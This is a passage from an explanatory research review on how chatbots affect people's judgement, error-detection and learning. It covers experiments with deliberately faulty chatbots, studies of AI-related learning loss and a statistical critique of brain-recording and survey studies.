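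The argument is harder to defend for conversations with chatbots. Simon and Altay suggest that chatbots persuade by offering facts, and may therefore be more persuasive when the evidence supports them. But *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, e-mc2.gr's commentary on two later studies, reports that false claims persuaded people as well as true ones did. In one of the studies, between 15% and 40% of the chatbots' factual claims were probably misinformation, depending on the model. A chatbot also doesn't have to compete for attention as a fake article does, because the user is already talking to it.

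The demand-side argument also barely covers unchecked answers to ordinary questions. A resident who asks how many people died on the city's roads wants the truth but may get a false answer. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set such accidental errors aside because they saw no clear way for them to spread and do serious harm. Simon and Altay later argued that friends and colleagues also make mistakes, and that people cope with those without changing their political views much. That comparison is weaker when millions of people get the same errors from one model. Most of the evidence on demand also comes from wealthy democracies with strong news media.

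### Checking for people who had no fact-checker

Professional fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of claims, and many people have no fact-checking organisation that works in their language. A chatbot can respond to almost any claim at any hour. Simon and Altay suggest that such tools could bring good information to linguistic minorities, first-time voters and rural electorates, whom mainstream media often neglect. *The seven roles of generative AI* (Nygren, Spearing and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as a possible teacher and persuader as well as a source of information, but warns that it can invent facts, reinforce bias and manipulate people. In some experiments, conversations with chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

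How much a person gains from AI depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose a parent hears in a voice message that a vaccine causes infertility. Asking a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten is much better than forwarding the message unchecked, but it may be worse than ringing a nurse. AI therefore helps if most of its users previously checked nothing, but it may make matters worse if many have stopped using a better source. The benefit is also uncertain for speakers of small languages, because developers have less text in those languages to train and test their models on.

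The Reuters Institute's *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”* raises a longer-term objection, predicting that AI will make the truth harder to reach and starve many of the institutions that establish it.

### Answers, hints and product choices

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, compare a chatbot with a mentor. If a student keeps asking for solutions to coding problems, a mentor will eventually talk to them about learning to code instead of giving another solution, while a chatbot will solve the next problem. Liu and colleagues blame the way companies build these products, which they describe as "optimized only for short-term helpfulness".

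When a model is trained on ratings, raters who compare two replies to the same question will often prefer the complete one. If users lose some skill because they receive complete replies, the loss appears later, in work the raters never see, so the ratings can't reflect it.

The user's choices matter too. The tenant in the earlier example could ask a chatbot whether the 20% cut applies to the original rent or the higher one, then calculate the new rent without its help. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, participants who had used an assistant for hints later did better alone than those who had used it for answers, but they had chosen how to use it, so the two groups may already have differed.

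If that difference results from how people used the assistant, much of the harm comes from product choices that companies could change. A chatbot could ask the tenant for an estimate before giving the figure, or explain the step the tenant had missed. Researchers have built and tested several designs of this kind. The mixed record of earlier tools fits this view reasonably well, since teachers can decide when pupils use calculators, but nobody makes drivers practise without satellite navigation.

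However, users may prefer a chatbot that simply gives them the answer. In the same experiment, 61% of those with an assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers directly. A company whose chatbot held answers back could lose customers to competitors, and an optional study mode helps only those who turn it on. Liu and colleagues call Socratic chatbots, which respond with guiding questions, "band-aids", because users are still tempted to offload their thinking. They want developers to optimise partly for users' long-term abilities, but companies that did so could also lose customers.

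The 61% may overstate how fixed this preference is. The participants were doing fractions for a flat fee, with no penalty for wrong answers and little reason to learn. Someone preparing for an exam has more reason to want practice. Schools and employers can also choose tools for their pupils and staff, although a pupil with a phone can still open another chatbot.

Another weakness of the design-and-use view is that almost any bad result can be blamed on bad design. To make the view testable, its proponents have to specify in advance which design would prevent the harm, and then show that people will keep using that design.

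### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations on six questions. A single study is unlikely to settle any of these questions, but some results would be hard to reconcile with at least one of the views.

| Question | Would count against the erosion view | Would count against the view that AI mostly helps | Would count against the design-and-use view |
|---|---|---|---|
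| Do people notice when the AI is wrong? | They follow wrong advice far less often than right advice | They follow both about equally, even on questions they could have answered alone | Warnings, incentives and different interfaces change nothing |
| Do people think less well once the AI is gone? | Months of regular use leave unaided performance the same or better | Regular users lose skills they still need | People assigned at random to receive hints lose as much as those assigned to receive answers |
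| Do chatbots strengthen existing beliefs? | Everyday conversations move users towards the evidence, even when it contradicts them | Everyday conversations make users more certain but no more accurate | A model trained not to flatter hardens beliefs as much as a sycophantic one |
| Do AI fact-checks improve discernment? | Discernment rises and stays higher without the AI | Belief in true claims falls as much as belief in false ones | Showing the evidence works no better than giving a bare verdict |
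| Does society's fact-checking capacity shrink? | People and organisations publish more sound checks as AI use spreads | They publish fewer, and nothing replaces the lost work | Capacity shrinks just as fast where AI companies link to and pay their sources |
| Will people use tools that make them think? | They keep using such tools, and their judgement holds up | People who use ordinary chatbots end up with much worse judgement than people who use these tools | They turn the feature off or switch to a rival |

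## Whether people notice when the AI is wrong

To test whether people notice an AI's errors, researchers need questions with known answers and an AI that gets some of them wrong. Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia and colleagues, and Jones and colleagues published such experiments in 2026. All three teams made sure the AI would often be wrong, so their results show how people respond to errors, not how often chatbots make them.

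### Puzzles with a secretly faulty chatbot

Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In their first study, 121 people solved the puzzles alone in a university laboratory. Another 238 had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each question and could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation either way. On a puzzle like the bat and ball, the wrong answer would be 10 cents.

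Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was correct and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong, so they missed most of its errors. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was faulty. Both scores include questions on which they didn't consult it.

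The 79.8% figure overstates the harm the faulty chatbot did, because it gave the same wrong answer that many people reach by themselves. People working alone missed 54% of the puzzles, and people using the faulty chatbot missed 68.5%, a net increase of about one puzzle in seven.

Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Some of that increase was justified, since accuracy over all the questions also rose, from 45.8% to about 51%. But the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from about 20 points to about 26. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

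The second study gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On one question answered without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit still got 71.3% right when the chatbot was accurate, far more than people without a limit got right on their own. When the chatbot was faulty, they got 12.1% right, compared with 20.4% for chatbot users without a time limit.

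In the third study, with 450 participants, Shaw and Nave paid about half of them 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, but still accepted most of it. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. The study can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same people received both.

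Shaw and Nave then pooled the data from 1,372 people, including a small online sample. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt wrong answers, while those with a higher need for cognition or higher scores on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

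### How often the chatbot has to be right

These figures can be used to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be before access to it raises people's average score. Suppose it is right on a share p of the questions. Users then score 71.0% on that share and 31.5% on the rest, and they break even with people working alone when

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8

This gives 39.5p = 14.3, so p is about 0.36. In this task, access raised average accuracy whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. The same calculation works for the third study:

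| Group in Shaw and Nave's experiments | Right when alone | Right with an accurate chatbot | Right with a faulty chatbot | Break-even accuracy of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Motivated people may therefore need a better chatbot to benefit, because they do better unaided. The 53% is a rough estimate, since each participant in Study 3 answered only one question without the chatbot. Sampling error in that unaided score means the figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 71%.

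The calculation assumes that people would consult the chatbot and follow its advice just as often if its accuracy changed. That is plausible over seven puzzles without feedback, because participants have little to learn from. Over months, people might notice that a chatbot is bad and stop consulting it, which would limit their losses. They might also come to trust a good one so much that they catch even fewer of its mistakes.

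Taken at face value, the break-even point favours the view that AI mostly helps. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, participants in Study 1 would have scored about 67%, well above their unaided 45.8%. Copying every answer would have scored 90%, so on this task they would have lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. Defenders of the erosion view can reply that they are concerned about missed errors and unjustified confidence, which a higher average score does not remove. Study 3 supports the view that the effect depends on design and use, since payment and feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice. However, these measures fell far short of closing the gap between scores with an accurate chatbot and scores with a faulty one.

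### Questions the AI was expected to fail

Shaw and Nave's participants had to give an answer, but Marcoccia and colleagues let people say "I don't know" in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*.

The researchers chose these details because little online text describes them, so a language model is likely to invent an answer. If the advice had been good, they could not have told careless acceptance from sensible trust. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. When the researchers tried newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, these often answered correctly, though all three failed on the hardest question, about a character's car.

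In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Some participants in the later experiments won 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

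| Experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment and reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, automatic advice, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
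| Study 4, automatic advice, payment and reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The fall in correct answers is stronger evidence of a problem than the fall in "I don't know" answers. Unpaid participants were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. If they had used the AI only where they knew nothing, they would still have answered correctly where they did know, so many must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, access to AI raised unpaid participants' average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

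Payment made people more careful. They asked the AI less often (in Study 3, for an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3) and got more answers right when AI was available. But payment had little effect on how often they declined to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on saying "I don't know", but found no sign of this in the three experiments that tested it.

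Under this payment rule, people can expect to gain from answering only if they are more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, paid participants with AI declined to answer 8% of the questions, got 16% right and 76% wrong, and so lost about six cents a question, compared with about half a cent for those without AI.

However, nobody had told the participants that the AI was unreliable on these questions. Someone who knew from experience that chatbots are usually right could reasonably have trusted this one. Without payment, there was no penalty for repeating its answer. The results therefore show that people did not recognise a kind of question on which the AI was weak, which is a narrower failing than giving up judgement altogether. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much.

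### Learning from the AI's record

People who can't spot individual errors might still learn that a particular chatbot is unreliable. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which in most conditions was a chatbot instructed to argue for one of the two options. The adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

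Participants were told the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. In both, the last conversation was about a question the participant was unsure about, and the adviser was right about half the time. In the third experiment, feedback was assigned at random and the last conversation was a harder test. The adviser argued for the wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The table gives the share of participants who ended up agreeing with the adviser.

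| Last question in Jones and colleagues' experiments | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

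With feedback, people relied much less on an adviser with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Even with feedback, 61% of unsure participants followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. When people in that group were asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, their average answer was 2.5 out of 7.

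Participants who received no feedback did resist some errors. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, about questions they felt sure of, a chatbot that disagreed with them persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Yet those who received only wrong advice trusted the chatbot no less on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot is unreliable.

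The fourth experiment compared chatbots with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. This difference appeared in the first conversation, before either had a track record. On the last question, a chatbot with a perfect record persuaded 90% of participants, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

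These human advisers were other participants who had to defend a randomly chosen option, often on a subject they knew little about. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. The comparison therefore shows that people defer more to a chatbot than to an uninformed stranger, but not how a chatbot would compare with a doctor or a teacher.

Participants who rated themselves as more expert were more often right at first, but it was no harder to persuade them to change their answers. Those with a higher need for cognition were somewhat harder to persuade, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

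### What people say they do at work

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described about three real tasks, such as drafting a letter or summarising a report, and said whether they had thought critically during each one. They reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 tasks, or 59%.

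Participants were less likely to report critical thinking when they were confident that the AI could do the task, and more likely to report it when they were confident in their own ability. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, point out that general trust in AI did not predict critical thinking once the survey's other measures were taken into account. Whether workers think critically about an answer may therefore depend less on their general trust in AI than on how well they think it can do the task.

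When workers described how they checked AI output, 114 of the 319 mentioned comparing it with outside sources. Only 23 mentioned looking up the sources the AI had cited. These are minimum figures, because the workers answered in their own words and may have left things out. Some said they had too little time to think critically, or found it hard to improve the AI's answers on unfamiliar subjects.

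The survey covers real work, unlike the experiments, but it can't show whether people noticed the AI's errors. A worker who missed a mistake would not know to report it, and one who remembers thinking critically may still have accepted a wrong answer. It is also unclear whether confidence in the AI makes people check less, or whether people check mainly on tasks where the AI has been wrong before.

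### Rigged errors, small stakes and puzzles

One objection is that the researchers rigged the experiments. Current chatbots rarely get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong, and they don't normally receive secret instructions to defend a false answer. Accepting 80% of wrong answers would do little harm if errors were rare. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and its users accept 80% of those errors, they accept a wrong answer to 4% of their questions.

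The rigging also affects how convincing the errors were. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers that people already find tempting, and Jones and colleagues' advisers were trying to persuade. An ordinary chatbot that has made an unintended mistake may back down when a user challenges it. This objection is weaker for the film experiments, because the model produced those wrong answers without being told to mislead. However, the researchers chose the questions and a model that usually got them wrong, and after the first experiment they used a fixed set of its recorded wrong answers.

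Another objection is that little was at stake. The payments were 10 or 20 cents a question, and Jones and colleagues paid nothing for accuracy. People may take more care over a medical question, and Microsoft Research, where most of Lee's co-authors work, says its survey suggests that people review AI output more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. The experiments partly support this, since even small payments made people more selective. But payment never made people say "I don't know" as often as they did without AI, and nobody has tested whether larger sums would.

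The tasks are also unusual. A trick puzzle is designed to have an attractive wrong answer, but anyone can check the answer by doing the arithmetic, without looking anything up. The film questions, such as what colour a turtle is, cannot be answered by reasoning. Everyday questions to chatbots usually fall between these two, and people can often look for a second source.

Most of these experiments did not give people the option of checking an answer elsewhere. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Jones and colleagues excluded people who admitted using it. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere. The results therefore show how seldom people recognise an error from the answer alone, not how many errors they would catch if they were free to check. Even then, someone who has no doubts about an answer would have little reason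 to check it.

### Why people seldom find out

Feedback made the clearest difference in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but they give several reasons why people rarely get it in everyday life. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes mistakes hard to spot. The consequences of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear, and even then it can be hard to tell whether the advice caused them. A job applicant, for example, can be rejected for many reasons besides a poor covering letter. Historical, personal and political questions may never get a definite answer.

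The tenant who asks a chatbot about the new rent will probably find out if the answer is too low, because the landlord will say so. The resident who asks about road deaths will probably never learn that the chatbot used an unusually bad year for comparison. Programmers can discover at least some errors within seconds, because the code won't run. People who use the same chatbot for all these tasks may judge it by the ones where they find out about its mistakes, and then trust it on the others.

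### When errors become rare

More accurate models will make fewer errors, but each remaining error may be harder to catch. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, participants who had learned from feedback that their adviser was reliable followed its first mistake 67% of the time, even though they had been confident of the right answer. The figure was 38% among participants who had an equally reliable adviser but received no feedback. The feedback gave people good reason to trust the adviser, but that trust made them more likely to follow its mistake.

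The evidence that trust keeps growing as a chatbot builds a good record is weaker. In the fourth experiment, agreement with the always-right chatbot rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, but this increase could be due to chance. Agreement was high from the start, so it had little room to rise. Five short conversations are also weak evidence of what happens after a year of daily use.

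Rare errors are hard to learn from because people seldom notice them. Suppose a person asks a chatbot 20 questions a week and notices one error in five, roughly the rate at which participants in Shaw and Nave's first study rejected wrong advice. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the person notices an error about every two and a half weeks. If 1% are wrong, they notice one about every six months. Checking also becomes less worthwhile as errors become rarer. If each check takes five minutes, someone who checks every answer finds an error about every 50 minutes when 10% are wrong and about every eight hours when 1% are.

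Fewer errors still get through. This person accepts eight wrong answers in every 100 questions with the less accurate chatbot, but at most one with the more accurate chatbot, even if they stop checking altogether. More accurate AI therefore leaves people worse off only if the remaining errors are much more harmful, or if people start relying on it for more serious matters. A tenant who has stopped checking the chatbot's sums might also stop checking what it says about an eviction notice, where one mistake could do more harm than all the wrong sums together.

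## Whether people think less well once the AI is taken away

Someone who has stopped checking a chatbot's sums may still be able to do them. To find out, researchers have to take the AI away and measure how well people perform. They have done this with school pupils, university students, programmers and people recruited online, mostly within minutes or weeks after they used the AI. The results conflict, partly because the studies tested different kinds of loss.

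### Failing to learn, losing a skill and losing the will to try

Three people may do badly on the same percentages test for different reasons, and their scores alone don't show why. A pupil who let a chatbot do the homework may never have learned percentages. An accountant who learned them long ago may have become slow and error-prone after years of leaving them to software. Someone else may know how to take 20% off a rent but not bother to work it out.

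The difference matters because the pupil needs teaching, the accountant probably needs practice, and the third person needs a reason to make an effort. Researchers also need a different test for each problem. To detect a failure to learn, they can teach people something new with or without AI and test them afterwards. To detect a lost skill, they have to measure it, wait while people use AI for long enough to get out of practice, and measure it again. To detect a loss of will, they have to let people give up and count how often they do.

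Most experiments with generative AI test whether people fail to learn a skill, rather than whether they lose one they already have. The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, but that AI detected growths in images and was not generative.

### Fractions and reading after a short session with a chatbot

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and how often people gave up in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Just over half had a chatbot for the first 12. The researchers had given it every problem and solution in advance, so a participant could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did the last three alone. Participants could skip any problem.

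On those last three problems, people who had used the chatbot solved 57%, and people who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with a chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. That rule and an attention check together removed 3% of the chatbot group and 26% of the comparison group. The chatbot group therefore probably kept many weak participants who would have been dropped from the comparison group.

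This flaw could explain the whole gap. If the two groups were equally able at the start, about 44 of the 185 people left in the chatbot group would have dropped out had they worked alone. If those 44 solved none of the last three problems, the other 141 must have solved about 75% of them, no worse than the comparison group did.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by first giving everyone three easy problems to solve without help and using those to decide whom to exclude. The comparison group also had a panel of worked examples, which was removed when the chatbot was, so both groups lost some help. The gap was smaller, at six points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance, and it was about as large among people who had solved all three of the first problems.

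The third experiment, with 201 people, used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. For each question, participants read two short texts that disagreed and worked out how one author would respond to the other. In one pair, a team concludes from the chemistry of old bones that people in a region had taken up maize farming, and its critics reply that eating fish could leave similar traces. Participants answered five questions with or without a chatbot, then three alone.

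| Experiment | Solved alone after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, flaw repaired | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The difference in skipping in the second experiment could easily be due to chance. In the reading experiment it probably wasn't, although the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Skipped problems count as unsolved, so extra skipping could account for up to about half of the gap in problems solved in the two fraction experiments, with wrong answers making up the rest.

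The wrong answers are more likely to reflect a small failure to learn than fractions forgotten in a quarter of an hour. The comparison group had just practised on a dozen similar problems and seen the solution whenever they made a mistake, while many of the others had been copying. Liu and colleagues suggest that people skipped problems because work feels slower and harder after getting used to instant answers, and because people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Irritation may also have contributed, since the participants had lost the AI's help halfway through a task that paid the same whatever they scored. Because the test came straight afterwards, the experiments can't show whether any of these effects last until the next day.

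### Why the gap between answers and hints is weak evidence

In the second experiment, the 61% of chatbot users who had mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. Because participants chose how to use the chatbot, these results don't establish that copying does harm and hints don't.

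The groups scored similarly on the opening problems, but three easy problems measure ability only crudely and don't measure patience. The clearest sign that the groups may have differed from the start comes from the 12% who said they had ignored the chatbot. They solved 89% of the final problems, well above the comparison group. They can hardly have learned anything from a chatbot they didn't use, so they were probably better at fractions, or keener, to begin with. Similar differences could explain some or all of the gap between people who used the chatbot for answers and those who used it for hints.

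Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to be steered towards one way of using an AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six such experiments that steered learners away from letting the AI do the work, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. In four of the six, this raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 would put an average student ahead of about 58% of the class. The way people use AI therefore affects what they learn, although the size of the effect varies and steering did not raise scores in the other two experiments.

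### Practice that teaches less

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in ordinary mathematics lessons. The trial covered four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 and involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with a plain chatbot, some with a tutor version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI.

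KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without the chatbot. These are relative differences, so if pupils without AI had averaged 60 out of 100 on the test, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50. Pupils with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but did no better or worse on the test.

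The tutor version seems to have prevented the harm without producing a benefit. High practice scores could therefore mislead teachers, because a class whose scores have more than doubled appears to be learning fast.

This kind of loss can last for weeks. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a trial by André Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on a test weeks later. Barcaui attributes this to students skipping "desirable difficulties", the slow work of taking notes and quizzing oneself that fixes material in memory.

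Experienced adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years, to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library they had never used. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the research. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, out of 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

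The largest gap was on debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Programmers need this skill to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the comparison group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. But the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged copying. A programmer who expects to use a library for years has more reason to study it.

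### A decade of mathematics homework

Trials show how AI can affect learning under conditions researchers set. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the same effect in 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, between 2015 and 2025. They couldn't see who used AI, so they compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot within seconds, with graph problems, which are harder to hand over because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

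After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, students began to spend less time on word problems, while their time on graph problems stayed stable. Over eleven quarters, the relative fall reached 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students. Ten- and eleven-year-olds showed no detectable change.

Because students can spend less time without learning less, Rismanchian and colleagues also looked at results from a placement test that many American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. When students took it under supervision, their odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would take a score of 60% to about 53%. The estimate is imprecise, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. When students took the test unsupervised, their odds rose by 85%.

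Rismanchian and colleagues say they can find no explanation other than AI that fits the whole pattern. The fall in study time and the rise in unsupervised scores are hard to explain in any other way. The cause of the fall in supervised scores is less certain. Students who used AI during unsupervised tests would have raised those scores whatever was happening to their knowledge, so a separate change, such as schools teaching fewer word problems, could have lowered the supervised scores. The homework records and the test results also come from different groups of students, so nobody knows whether those who rushed their homework were the ones who later did badly. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

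### Trials in which AI helped or made no difference

Contractor and Reyes ran a trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that half scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. Some students broke the rules on this test, more often in the AI group, which may have inflated the gap. On a second test a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead. Graders also rated its new, unaided essays somewhat higher, but both of these later differences could be due to chance.

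Time spent on the task may explain much of the difference from the mathematics studies. Contractor and Reyes gave every student 35 minutes, and most used all of it. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Pupils who finish their homework early, by contrast, can stop working. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI users did as well in exams as other students if they spent as long on their homework. The loss in exam performance was concentrated among those who finished fastest.

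The kind of learning also differed. A good explanation can teach someone what carbon capture is, but people learn to divide fractions mainly by practising. More than half of the students with AI access asked it for explanations, and only 9% of those who used it had it write for them and did nothing else with it. Their first essays earned very high marks, but the advantage was gone a week later.

Students without AI thought that using it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect. People who believe AI teaches them this much have little reason to check what they can do without it.

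Other trials have found that using AI neither improved nor worsened later work without it. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a trial with 153 students on a university course in mathematical proof. Those who got an AI tutor several weeks before the others scored about 2.6 points higher on homework, but about the same on the next exam, which they took without AI. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), apparently an earlier paper on the same trial, adds that the homework gap disappeared once everyone had the tutor. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones.

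Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments and found that learners with AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average. This counts against the idea that AI generally damages learning. But Contractor and Reyes caution that many such studies test specially designed tutors, compare AI with another teaching method or let students choose how long to work. The average is therefore weak evidence about someone who uses an ordinary chatbot just to get homework done.

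There is also little evidence about the effects of years of use. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions, but this doesn't prove that length makes no difference. Trials that last for months are rare. Contractor and Reyes list one, a 12-week chess programme, but it compared two ways of giving players AI tips, so it can't show how they would have done without any.

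### Brain recordings and questionnaires

The most famous study in this field, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), is weaker than any of these trials. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain areas and felt the least ownership of their essays. In the first session, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 83% of them couldn't accurately quote from what they had just written. Kosmyna and colleagues called the result "cognitive debt". The phrase follows "technical debt", a software engineering metaphor for quick work that causes trouble later. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces that metaphor to 1992.

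Most of these findings describe people while they were using ChatGPT. It is unsurprising that the brain does less when ChatGPT is doing the writing, or that people can't quote sentences they didn't write. Only the fourth session tested people without ChatGPT after they had used it, and only some of its 18 participants were in that group. The others switched from writing alone to using ChatGPT.

In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants. They also object that Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the recordings without clearly explaining how they allowed for chance findings. At the usual threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 "significant" results even if there were no real effects. The paper counts a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in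 another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have less brain activity. For the fourth session, the paper reports that one group quoted its essays more accurately, but its discussion says the opposite. Participants in that session were also returning to topics they had already written about, so familiarity may have affected the results.

Stanković and colleagues also point out that people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who used no tools. This counts against the claim that more outside help means more cognitive debt.

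Surveys cover more people, but they can't show what caused what. Alam (2026), in *PAUSE*, summarises a study of 666 people by Michael Gerlich (2025). Those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, and the link was strongest among younger people. Gerlich's analysis suggests that cognitive offloading connects the two. But the results would look much the same if poor critical thinking led people to use AI more.

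Suppose 100 people who find it hard to weigh evidence average 50 points on a test of critical thinking, and 100 who find it easy average 70. Chatbots then become available and change nobody's score. In the first group, 60 people start using them daily because they want the help, compared with 20 in the second. A researcher who surveys all 200 will find that daily users average 55 points and everyone else about 63, but AI caused none of that gap. Statisticians call this reverse causation, and surveying more people does not remove it. Testing the same people before and after they start using chatbots would help, and so would choosing at random who gets one.

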